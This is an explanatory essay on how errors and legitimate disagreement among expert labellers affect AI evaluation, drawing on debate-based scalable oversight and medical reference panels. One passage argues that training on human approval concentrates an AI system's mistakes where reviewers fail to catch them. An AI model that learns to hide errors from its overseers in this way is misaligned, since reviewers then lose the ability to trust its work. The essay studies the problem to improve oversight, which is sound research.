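Stutz and colleagues consider reliability too hard to quantify, so they don't estimate this setting and instead report results for a range of values. The analyst's trust in the dermatologists, which is a normative assumption, therefore determines how much uncertainty the method attributes to the labelling, rather than anything in the rankings. Reporting a range is still much better than the usual practice, which amounts to complete trust in the labellers. Changing the setting moved measured performance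 by several percentage points, enough to affect which AI system looked best.

Even the right setting wouldn't separate error from legitimate disagreement, because Stutz and colleagues count both mistakes and subjective differences as annotation uncertainty. Examining the cases was more informative. Two other dermatologists reviewed some of the most uncertain ones and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to the annotators' mistakes or inexperience. The review was informal, and the two reviewers might share the annotators' blind spots.

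### Should each case have a single answer?

Researchers who build AI training data long treated disagreement as noise and removed it by majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how this view became less accepted. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the material rather than error by the people who label it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another persist as more people give ratings. Plank, who introduced the term "human label variation", pointed out that it affects data collection, training and evaluation. Perspectivists go further and want to preserve differing opinions even on tasks that are not obviously subjective. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) places Cabitza, Campagner and Basile in this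 group, which treats variation as potentially useful information for training and evaluation.

Perspectivists differ in how much they ask of developers. According to *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), weak perspectivism keeps all annotators' labels, while strong perspectivism also uses their disagreement to train and evaluate models. Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve human label variation as an end in itself. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets that attributed fewer than 25% of disagreements to pure annotation error.

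A developer who preserves every disagreement also preserves any that are errors. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) supports the use of varied labels but points out that some variation comes from misinterpretation. Even if a disagreement persists as more experts answer, that is weak evidence that it is legitimate. If a third of physicians mistakenly trust the antacid test, about a third of the marks will still reflect that mistake after a thousand physicians have answered.

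*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) sensibly declines to classify variation as signal or noise in advance. The perspectivists are right that a majority vote destroys information, but a developer can keep a label in a dataset without training on it. For tasks that need one decision, Xu and colleagues suggest courts as a useful model, since they issue a binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions alongside it. However, a label alone lacks the reasons that a judge gives in a published dissent.

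### Answers with no opinion behind them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't express any view, although both sides in this dispute usually assume they do. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses reward models.) The paper draws on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, partly to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

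In one dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. For example, one annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These counts cover only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common missing or constructed preferences are overall.

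In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for inconsistency could remove tolerant people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. A filter also wouldn't catch two people who each interpret "helpful" consistently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive.

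### Tolerating errors without finding them

If nobody can identify the mistaken judgements, developers could try to design oversight that works despite a few of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes this for debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and humans answer only some of the smaller questions the argument depends on.

Irving assumes that humans are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. One AI system defends the claim and another challenges it. The challenger may replace the human answers to any questions it chooses, up to a share ε of the total, and the defender wins only if its argument still holds. An argument that depends on one physician's answer about antacids would fail, because the challenger could reverse that answer, but one with several independent lines of support might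 still hold.

The challenger can replace a contested answer as easily as a mistaken one, so nobody has to decide which kind it is. But this would work only if contested answers were rare. Allowing for C's different standard would require an ε of at least 20%, and few arguments would probably still hold with an ε that large.

The method also depends on which questions count towards the total. Suppose physicians are wrong on 1 in 1,000 of the questions they normally face. If the debating systems learned to steer every argument towards those questions, the physicians would almost always be wrong, even though their error rate on ordinary questions would still be 0.1%. Irving therefore distinguishes the natural distribution of questions from the one that trained debaters produce. Developers can observe the debaters' distribution directly but may not know the natural one. The limit on errors is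 an assumption in either case.

In a comment on the proposal, the AI safety writer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger teams with more expertise and time, then compare those with the original answers. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

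Dai's objection is strong. Larger teams can share the original physician's mistakes. The second option measures how much error the system can tolerate and still be useful, which may be less than the error humans actually make. Dai also worried that the questions relevant to any one claim might be such a tiny fraction of all questions that the challenger could replace the answers to every one of them. Even true claims would then fail, and Irving's reply didn't address this.

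Human reviewers may also make more mistakes on AI work than on other work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose that a system makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 90. If training removes 80 of those 90 and none of the other 10, 20 mistakes remain and reviewers catch only 10 of them. The system makes far fewer mistakes, but the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 90% to 50%. Although this is an argument about the likely effect of training rather than a measurement, it is a good reason not to estimate ε from older or less heavily trained systems.

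Bowkis, Irving and colleagues also note that methods such as debate assume a human can answer each small question clearly and correctly, but they expect experts to disagree about some of these questions too. Breaking up a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but in their view it is an open question how far this is true of AI safety research.

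## Panels that discuss disagreements until they settle

Marks alone can't show whether a dissenting physician is mistaken, but she can discuss the case with her colleagues. When medical researchers have no gold standard, they often have several experts judge each case and then settle the differences by an agreed procedure. Watching experts argue reveals a lot about why they differ, but it isn't safe to infer from eventual agreement that somebody had made an error, or from deadlock that the disagreement was legitimate.

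### Four ways to settle a split

Suppose the three physicians have split 2–1 over the chest-pain reply. The developer could settle the matter in any of four ways:

- Take a majority vote. The criterion counts as not met, and nobody asks the third physician for her reasons.
- Call in a senior colleague. Two physicians mark every reply, and the senior one decides whenever they differ.
- Hold a discussion. The three physicians meet and talk until they agree.
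- Run anonymous rounds. Each physician writes down her reasons, reads the others' without knowing who wrote them, and marks the reply again. This follows the Delphi method, in which a facilitator also summarises everyone's position between rounds.

Discussions and anonymous rounds are forms of adjudication, in which experts review the cases they disagreed on and try to reach one answer.

If every physician is right on 90% of replies and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right on 97.2%. Two physicians and an equally accurate tie-breaker also reach 97.2%, because a third opinion matters only when the first two differ. They differ on 18% of replies, so the tie-breaker has far less to read than a third voter would. A perfect tie-breaker would raise accuracy only to 99%, because the first two physicians make the same mistake on the other 1% and the tie-breaker never sees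 those replies.

Some researchers prefer voting because it keeps the experts' judgments independent. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three doctors diagnosed each patient without seeing one another's answers, to prevent group pressure. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* describes a similar vote, with the useful addition that the researchers recorded the diagnosis as indeterminate if no majority formed.

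Readers often can't tell which design a study used. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues reviewed 81 medical studies that relied on panels for the correct diagnosis and found 17 combinations of procedures (*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, 2013). Only 29 of the studies explained how they had handled disagreements, and one of those had counted the disease as absent whenever the panel couldn't agree. Of the 81 studies, 83% left out something that a reader would need to repeat the procedure. The phrase "consensus diagnosis" was also ambiguous, since it could mean that the experts had talked until they agreed or merely that a panel had made the diagnosis.

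Reporting on expert panels still seems poor. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) sets out 20 reporting standards for these panels. The 30 randomly chosen studies checked against them omitted, on average, a third of the required information.

Panels are also small. Of the studies that reported panel size, nearly half used only two experts. Only seven of the 81 studies tested whether the panel's decisions were reproducible. Bertens and colleagues point out that this is easy to test by giving the panel a sample of its old cases again without showing it the first verdicts.

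### Photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-point scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discuss each one they had graded differently until they agreed.

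After the discussions, the specialists rated 210 photographs as showing moderate or worse disease. Working alone, each had caught between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote of the three would have caught 88.1% and missed 25, of which it would have graded 22 as completely healthy. Across all the photographs, the discussions raised the majority's grade 97 times and lowered it 16 times. We would expect this if the specialists were mostly pointing out lesions their colleagues had overlooked, because overlooking a lesion makes a grade too low. But the same pattern would appear if talking made everyone more cautious. The 88.1% also measures the specialists only against their own later agreement.

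Three ophthalmologists, who were not retina specialists, graded the same photographs. Their majority differed from the panel's consensus on 193, and a retina specialist gave a likely reason for each difference:

| Reason | Photographs | Panel's grade higher | Panel's grade lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 (36%) | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact or real lesion | 39 (20%) | 6 | 33 |
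| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 (16%) | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 (13%) | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 (10%) | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 (5%) | 5 | 5 |

Missed microaneurysms and artefacts look like errors, because a grader has little left to defend once somebody has pointed to the dot. Artefacts often come from dust or flaws on the lens and so recur across many photographs, which means a grader who learns to recognise one can correct a whole series of mistakes. In both rows, most of the differences also go in one direction.

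Disputes over whether a red spot is a haemorrhage or a microaneurysm go in both directions almost equally. This pattern fits an unclear boundary better than a common oversight, though random slips could also produce it. If the photograph shows nothing else, this choice determines whether the grade is mild or moderate. The specialists also found the official definitions unclear about the extent of lesions, such as whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. They agreed on more precise definitions, and many of their disagreements then disappeared.

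These reasons are one specialist's opinion, and some of them are odd. In 6 of the 69 cases of a "missed microaneurysm", the panel gave a lower grade than the ophthalmologists, but if the ophthalmologists had missed something, their grade should have been the lower one. Perhaps the panel missed it, or the specialist chose the wrong reason.

Discussion can also settle a dispute in which everyone has read the photograph correctly. When the specialists looked for signs of swelling at the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). The protocol for this set of photographs set the limit at one disc diameter, and they corrected the mistake in discussion. The specialists who used the wider limit had applied the wrong rule for the task, although it was the correct rule for another set of photographs in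 the same project.

The reference standard also affected how much the researchers' AI system seemed to have improved. They measured how well it ranked photographs with moderate or worse disease above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.952 for the older system to 0.986 for the new one when judged by the specialists' majority vote. It rose from 0.942 to 0.986 when judged by the consensus after discussion.

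### Sleep recordings that stayed in dispute

The retina specialists had to reach agreement, but Schaekermann and colleagues, whose taxonomy of disagreement came up at the start, let their experts remain divided. They recruited 36 sleep technologists, split them into 12 panels of three and gave each panel one patient's overnight recording. The technologists sorted every 30-second window into one of five stages, from wakefulness to deep sleep.

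Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). Each technologist then took one turn reviewing the disputed windows. She could see her colleagues' labels and reasons under pseudonyms, and had to cite at least one official scoring rule for her own choice. After all three turns, 1,667 of the disputed windows (37%) were still unresolved.

The best predictor of deadlock was a dispute over slow waves, which mark deep sleep. When some panel members cited slow waves and others didn't, the odds of deadlock were about 170 times as high, other things being equal. The odds were about 9 times as high for disputes over low-amplitude mixed-frequency activity, a faint background pattern typical of light sleep, and about 7 times as high for disputes over brief arousals. Disputes that involved a major body movement were much more likely than others to end in agreement.

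A plausible explanation is that a colleague can point to a body movement, whereas slow waves require a judgement of quantity. Under the usual rule, a window counts as deep sleep if slow waves fill at least a fifth of it, and two careful people can easily disagree about whether a window meets that threshold. A smaller pilot, reported in *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), fits this explanation. Technologists who cited sleep spindles or K-complexes, which are short and distinctive, were more likely to change their label in that round, while those who cited the faint background pattern or arousals were more likely to keep it.

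But the figure of 170 overstates how much we learn from the dispute. Technologists cited rules to support the labels they chose, so two people who ended with different labels would naturally have cited different features. A panel that can't agree between medium and deep sleep will therefore almost always appear to disagree about slow waves.

### Two panels, one set of X-rays

If discussion mainly corrects errors, two panels that discuss the same cases separately should reach much the same answers. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues tested this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021). They divided nine radiologists into two groups and used 1,100 chest X-rays. Three radiologists from each group read every X-ray for six findings, first alone and then in anonymous written rounds with the other two readers from their group.

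Discussion ended 88% of the disagreements within two rounds, and the researchers settled the rest by majority vote. The table gives the agreement between the two groups as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. "Any reader" means that a finding counts as present if at least one of the three radiologists reported it.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
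|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Radiologists within each panel mostly came to agree, but the two panels still differed a good deal. They reached opposite conclusions about one suspected pneumothorax. Air was either present around the lung or not, so one panel must have been wrong.

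No single method was best for every finding. Fractures are easy to overlook, but readers usually accept them once a colleague points them out, and the first panel ended up marking every disputed fracture as present. For fractures, counting a finding as present if any reader reported it worked as well as discussion and takes much less effort. For cloudy areas, that rule was no better than using a single reader, because the radiologists could all see the cloudy area but disagreed about what to call it. Discussion helped most with oedema, where the difficulty is deciding how much fluid is enough to report, but agreement remained poor.

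The panels also differed in strictness. After discussion, the second panel reported between 25 and 66 more positive results than the first for every finding except fractures. Discussion had resolved most disagreements within each panel, but this difference between the panels remained. An AI system that matched the second panel perfectly would appear to raise dozens of false alarms if a developer tested it against the first.

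If two panels reach different answers on the same X-ray, at most one is right, so low agreement between panels limits how accurate they can be. A study with a single panel would never reveal this problem. High agreement doesn't establish accuracy, though, because both panels could overlook the same fracture.

### Ten difficult breast biopsies

Even very experienced specialists can fail to settle a question after long discussion. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 breast pathologists from the UK and Ireland whether ten biopsies showed atypia. The biopsies were deliberately hard cases on which local experts had already failed to agree. A woman diagnosed with atypia has a further biopsy procedure and, if that finds no cancer, yearly mammograms for five years, whereas a woman without atypia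 returns to routine screening.

Working alone, the pathologists were unanimous on two biopsies. After two online meetings to go through the features of each case, they were unanimous on four. The paper reports that overall agreement rose from 64.1% to 77.2%. The published votes imply a smaller rise in the chance that two of the pathologists would agree, from about 65% to 73%.

Some of the new agreement may have come from absences. Only 11 of the 13 pathologists gave a second opinion on six of the biopsies, and only nine did on the other four. On one biopsy the vote went from 11–2 in favour of atypia to 11–0, which could have happened without anyone changing their mind if the two dissenters were absent. But on another the vote went from 9–4 to 11–0, so at least two people must have switched.

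On a third biopsy, ten of the 13 panelists initially saw atypia, but after the meetings the vote was 6–3 against it. Even if all four absentees had originally seen atypia, at least three of the nine who voted must have changed their minds. The patient's care would have depended on whether the majority vote was taken before or after the meetings.

The pathologists sometimes disagreed about what a feature meant even after they had all seen it. In some of the hardest cases, one group took the loss of the cells' orderly alignment as a sign of atypia, while others cited it as a reason to rule atypia out. This disagreement looks much less like an oversight than the missed microaneurysms do. El Sheikh and colleagues suggest clearer criteria or a new diagnostic category, because the current definition doesn't cover all the forms of mild atypia that pathologists see.

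The pathologists voted 8–5 and then 8–3 that one biopsy showed atypia. After extra stains revealed an abnormal population of cells, they agreed that the atypia was real. They had been divided because the original slide didn't contain enough information, so another meeting about the same slide might not have helped.

For the other cases, the patients' outcomes can't show who was right, because El Sheikh and colleagues had selected patients whose later biopsy procedure showed no remaining atypia or cancer and whose next mammogram was normal.

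### What agreement and deadlock can hide

People can agree because one of them dominates the conversation. *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling* (Schaekermann, Law and colleagues) describes three sleep technologists who met in person to discuss 30 disputed windows. They had no time limit and could declare a window irresolvable, but they reached unanimous agreement on all 30. The kappa between the final labels and each technologist's original labels was 0.63 for one, 0.50 for another, and 0.02 for the third, which is close to the level expected by chance.

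Across all 1,920 windows that the three had labelled, she agreed with the majority about as well as her colleagues did, so she wasn't a careless scorer. She may have been wrong about these 30, or she may have given way to the others. The sample is too small to tell, but the team had reason to suspect that she gave way. In their in-person sessions, Schaekermann and colleagues noticed a bias towards the most dominant experts and those whom the others considered most expert, which is why their later system hid everyone's identity. No cases deadlocked in person, while 37% did in the anonymous rounds, though the two studies used different people and recordings.

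Anonymity hides status, but experts can still see which answer the majority favours. The sleep-staging system displayed the number of votes for each stage, and in early tests some technologists relabelled disputed windows without opening their colleagues' comments. They may have noticed their own mistakes on a second look, or gone along with the majority. In response, the designers made the comments open automatically, but technologists could still relabel a window without reading them.

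Evidence about fatigue is thinner because none of these studies measured it, but the workload makes it a reasonable worry. Each sleep panel had an average of 379 disputed windows, and every relabelling required a form. A tired technologist could have copied a colleague's label and cited the same rule, and the record would look the same as if she had been persuaded. The shrinking attendance at the breast pathologists' meetings may also reflect the burden of long discussions, or simply busy schedules.

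Deadlock doesn't prove that both sides have a good case either. The odds of deadlock were more than twice as high on panels where only some technologists had switched on a frequency filter, which removes part of the signal from the display, so members were looking at different pictures of the same recording. The odds were about 1.8 times as high on panels that mixed more and less experienced members. The researchers suggest that some experienced members may have kept to their usual reasons and overlooked details noticed by colleagues who followed the rules. That would be stubborn error, but without a gold standard this is a guess, and the less experienced members may have been the ones who were wrong.

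The procedure can also leave a disagreement unresolved. Each technologist had only one turn, so the first to review a window never got to answer the other two. Another round might have resolved some of the 1,667 deadlocks.

The reason an expert changed her mind is better evidence of who was right than the change itself. In one of the X-ray discussions, a radiologist who was outvoted on whether a heart was enlarged convinced the others by measuring its width against the chest, a check anyone can repeat. If a physician changes her mark after a colleague points out the message about jaw pain, she had probably missed the message. If she writes only "happy to go with the group", the developer has learned nothing about who was right and should keep her original mark on file.

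### Mistakes that never reach the panel

The breast pathologists in the UK and Irish study discussed all ten of their biopsies, but the retina, sleep and X-ray panels discussed only the cases their members had disagreed on. If all three retina specialists overlooked the same microaneurysm, they never discussed that photograph, and B-Path's reference panel of breast pathologists could miss shared errors in the same way. AI developers who ask experts to review only the cases where a human and an AI grader disagree will badly misjudge the accuracy of both.

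Suppose the two grade 1,000 replies as adequate or inadequate. Each is right 90% of the time, and on 60 replies, or 6%, they are wrong together:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Human wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The human and the AI disagree on 80 of 1,000 replies. A perfect reviewer examines those 80 and finds that the AI was wrong on 40. Nobody checks the other 920, so the AI appears to have made 40 mistakes in total, which would make it 96% accurate. The human also appears to be 96% accurate.

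The review has made the estimate worse. If the developer had simply treated the human's marks as correct, the AI would have scored 92%, which is 2 points too high. After a flawless review, the score is 6 points too high. In general, when there are only two possible answers and the reviewer is perfect:

apparent accuracy = true accuracy + share of cases on which both are wrong

If the two graders' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of replies, and the AI would appear to be 91% accurate. The distortion becomes serious when they make the same mistakes, which is likely if the AI learned from human grades.

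Microbiologists argued about this problem in the 1990s, when new DNA-based tests for chlamydia were replacing laboratory culture. Culture misses some infections, so the new test was often right when it was positive and culture was negative, and counting every such result as a false alarm would have been unfair. Laboratories therefore settled the conflicts with a third test, the discrepancy (or discrepant) analysis mentioned earlier. The statistician Alula Hadgu objected that the new test's own results helped determine which samples were retested.

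Hadgu's objection is right. Only samples on which the new and old tests disagree get a third test. If the third test agrees with the new one, an apparent mistake by the new test is removed. If it agrees with the old one, the mistake stays, but no mistakes can be added. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* confirms that the method usually makes a test look better than it is.

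In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, for example, the new test appeared to give the correct negative result for 88.6% of uninfected women before the researchers resolved the discrepant samples, and for 93.6% afterwards. Some of this improvement is probably real, because the comparison test would have missed some infections, but the calculation can't separate that from the bias.

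Researchers still use the method. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a study of a chlamydia test in Fiji, states that samples were not tested further if the two tests agreed. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, the test's agreement on positive samples rose to 95.3% after researchers investigated 62 discrepant results.

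The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example with 1,000 replies, the reviewer could check 200 of the 920 on which the human and the AI agreed, bringing the total she reads to 280 instead of 1,000. She should find about 13 mistakes in the sample, or 6.5%, which implies about 60 in all 920. Adding the 40 she found among the disagreements gives 100 mistakes and an accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

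The reviewer shouldn't know which replies were disputed, or she may approve the ones the human and the AI agreed on without checking them carefully. She may also share their mistakes, so at least part of the sample should be checked by experts with different training or against a gold standard, if one exists.

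## Asking experts to explain and re-judge their own labels

A physician may be the best person to spot mistakes in her own marking. Overseer error includes judgements that the overseer would reject on reflection, so a developer can ask her to write a reason for each mark, wait until she has partly forgotten it, and then ask whether she still agrees with the mark. If she withdraws it, it was probably an error, but if she keeps it, it may be a defensible view. Unlike a panel, this method doesn't require her and her colleagues to agree on one answer.

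*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried this on ordinary English sentences. Its dataset, VariErr (short for "variation versus error"), uses natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two statements and decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Earlier annotators had disagreed on all 500 items, so disagreement was more common than it would be in a random sample.

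### How VariErr worked

1. Four annotators, working alone, gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 label–reason pairs.
2. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the pairs for every item, including her own, without names. For each pair, she said whether the reason made sense for the label.
3. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it. If even one author stood by her reason, the label survived.

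In one item, the first statement is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility." The second is that these students will be delighted to see how sad it is. The table shows who accepted each reason in the second round.

| Label (author) | Reason, shortened | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (2) | "Can savor" implies "will be delighted" | yes | yes (own) | no | no |
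| Neutral (1) | Unclear whether they will be delighted | no (own) | no | yes | yes |
| Neutral (3) | They may be delighted or tortured | no | no | yes (own) | yes |
| Contradiction (4) | To savor is to understand, not to enjoy | no | no | don't know | no (own) |

Annotator 4 had misunderstood "savor" and withdrew the "contradiction" label, so that label was an error. Annotator 1 also reconsidered and accepted the case for "entailment", but annotator 3 stood by "neutral", so that label remained. The four finally split two against two, and each side rejected the other's reasons. The remaining split looks like legitimate disagreement, since the answer depends on how literally one reads "can savor".

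Annotators sometimes catch mistakes in their own labels that other annotators miss. Another item pairs a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with a statement that they can cost as much as $5. Annotator 2 labelled this a contradiction but later withdrew the label, rightly, because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. Two of the other three annotators accepted Annotator 2's reason for the withdrawn label. One of them had labelled the item "neutral" and accepted the reasons for both labels, although only one of the labels could be correct. The annotators were judging whether a reason made sense, which is a less strict test than whether the label was right.

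### What the annotators withdrew

Annotators upheld 1,712 of the 1,933 pairs they had written (89%), and at least two of their three colleagues upheld 1,601 (83%). Krippendorff's alpha for the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the pairs that annotators had withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they instead removed the pairs that colleagues had rejected. The 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because deleting the labels that most colleagues reject will raise agreement whether or not those labels are wrong.

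Counting each label once per item, the annotators gave 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors by the researchers' definition. The average item had 1.76 labels before the second round and 1.50 afterwards, so much of the disagreement remained. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 37.6% of the items contained a self-identified error. But 129 errors can affect at most 129 items, or 26%, so the higher figure must include items where one annotator withdrew a reason for a label and another upheld the same label.

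Authors withdrew 16% of their "entailment" pairs and 18% of their "contradiction" pairs, but only 6% of their "neutral" ones. Colleagues rejected 118 of the "neutral" pairs, and the authors stood by 92 of them. "Neutral" is easy to defend because the first statement nearly always leaves something out. Some of the 92 are probably reasonable readings and others are probably mistakes that the authors persisted in, but the withdrawal test can't distinguish the two.

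### Finding the errors automatically

Re-judging takes a lot of time, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether automated methods could predict which labels the annotators would withdraw. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures how close to the top a method ranks the errors, and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Method | Average precision | Errors in its top 100 |
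|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Datamaps (flags labels that a small model finds hard to learn) | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the annotators' reasons | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Number of the four annotators who gave the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| Number of approvals from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

The simple count of annotators did well partly because the researchers defined an error as a label withdrawn by every annotator who gave it. If each annotator withdrew 11% of her labels at random, a label given by one annotator would be an error 11% of the time, and a label given by two would be an error only about 1% of the time. Even so, 58 of the 100 labels that the count ranked as most suspicious were not errors, so deleting unpopular labels would have removed more upheld labels than mistakes. The best result, 50.4, came from using the count first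 and Datamaps to break ties.

Later results with other models are no better. In *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), four open-weight models wrote their own reasons for each label and then rated those reasons. The best, Llama-3.3-70B, reached an average precision of 26.8. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's score, because GPT-4 rated reasons that people had written. All four models are also far behind the strongest systems of late 2026, which might do much better.

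Zuo and colleagues also trained two small models on the VariErr labels and tested how well they predicted the spread of 100 crowdworkers' answers to other items. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn increased the distance between the predictions and the crowd's answers by almost half. This doesn't show that the withdrawn labels were right, since crowds make mistakes too. But developers may need different data to predict what people will say than to learn what they would say on reflection. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict disagreement that used only VariErr's first round, so a perfect entry would have had to reproduce labels that annotators later withdrew.

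### One correct answer or several?

The framework from Chew and colleagues for separating the sources of disagreement also allows each person to have her own idea of the correct answer. When annotator i labels item j on occasion t, the label depends on

f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

Here μ_j is the reading that people share, and δ_ij is the annotator's lasting departure from it on that item. The other terms are the item's difficulty (β), the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness (ρ), and her state that day (σ). If there is only one correct answer, δ is zero. Two annotators with similar departures should tend to accept each other's labels, which Chew and colleagues call alignment.

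They use VariErr's second round to test whether a task behaves as if it had one correct answer or several. The model estimates the chance that a judge accepts a label:

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + author + judge + item + author–judge pair

If there is one correct answer, most of the variation should come from the items, because some confuse everybody. If there are several, the authors and the author–judge pairs should matter much more than the items. The variances for VariErr were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for author–judge pairs and 0.02 for authors.

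Neither pattern fits. Judges account for the most variation, and items account for far more than authors or pairs. By these estimates, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept a typical label 77% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept it 97% of the time. That difference could be level noise, which doesn't require judges to have different ideas of the truth. Chew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that VariErr is closer to a task with several correct answers, citing the variation among judges and pairs. The evidence from pairs is weak, because 4 of the 16 pairs are people judging their own labels. If people tend to approve their own work, that would add to the pair variance even if no two annotators thought alike.

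Their results also depend heavily on what counts as an error. Items account for more of the variation than annotators when an error means departing from the consensus, but when it means withdrawing one's own label, annotators account for much of the variation and items for almost none. An annotator one standard deviation more willing than average to withdraw labels would withdraw about 21% of hers, compared with about 2% for an annotator one standard deviation less willing. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that penalising withdrawals is risky. Someone who withdraws many labels may be careless or may just be more willing to admit mistakes, and a developer who penalised withdrawals would teach everyone to stop admitting them.

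The evidence for occasion noise is weaker than it first appears, because nobody labelled the items again on a second day. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label twice and treated the two scores as repeat measurements. The first score depended on whether the label matched the consensus, and the second also considered whether the labeller still accepted her reason for it. Oddly, the second rule counted a label as correct if it differed from the consensus and the labeller had rejected it.

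δ or ρ would also include a physician's lasting belief in the antacid test, along with defensible attitudes to risk. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that stable patterns of disagreement may come from shared shortcuts or unequal expertise, and they describe their test as evidence, not proof, of legitimate variation.

### Scientists who recognised their own mistakes

Specialists also admit mistakes when they see a better answer. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got only 34% of them right after an average of more than 30 minutes with access to the web. Experts in the question writer's field chose the writer's answer 65% of the time.

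Rein and colleagues then read the experts' comments. In about a quarter of the disagreements between an expert and the question writer, the expert said she had made a mistake or described how she had gone wrong. Discounting those mistakes raises agreement from 65% to 74%. The remaining 26% includes both flawed questions and mistakes the experts never recognised, so it is a rough upper limit on the share of flawed questions.

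An expert who describes her mistake gives better evidence than one who only withdraws an answer, because other people can check what she describes. But her admission doesn't show that the question is sound, since she may have overlooked a fault in it. On one quantum physics question, the first expert admitted to a "careless mistake" and said he liked the question. The second expert pointed out that its wording was wrong, and a formula in it later turned out to be wrong too. The first expert's admission was probably still fair, because the intended answer was recognisable.

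The researchers used these admissions to choose GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. They kept a question if both experts had answered it correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear mistake. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. This suggests that few of the subset's official answers are wrong, although the questions have been public for three years and some may have been in the model's training data.

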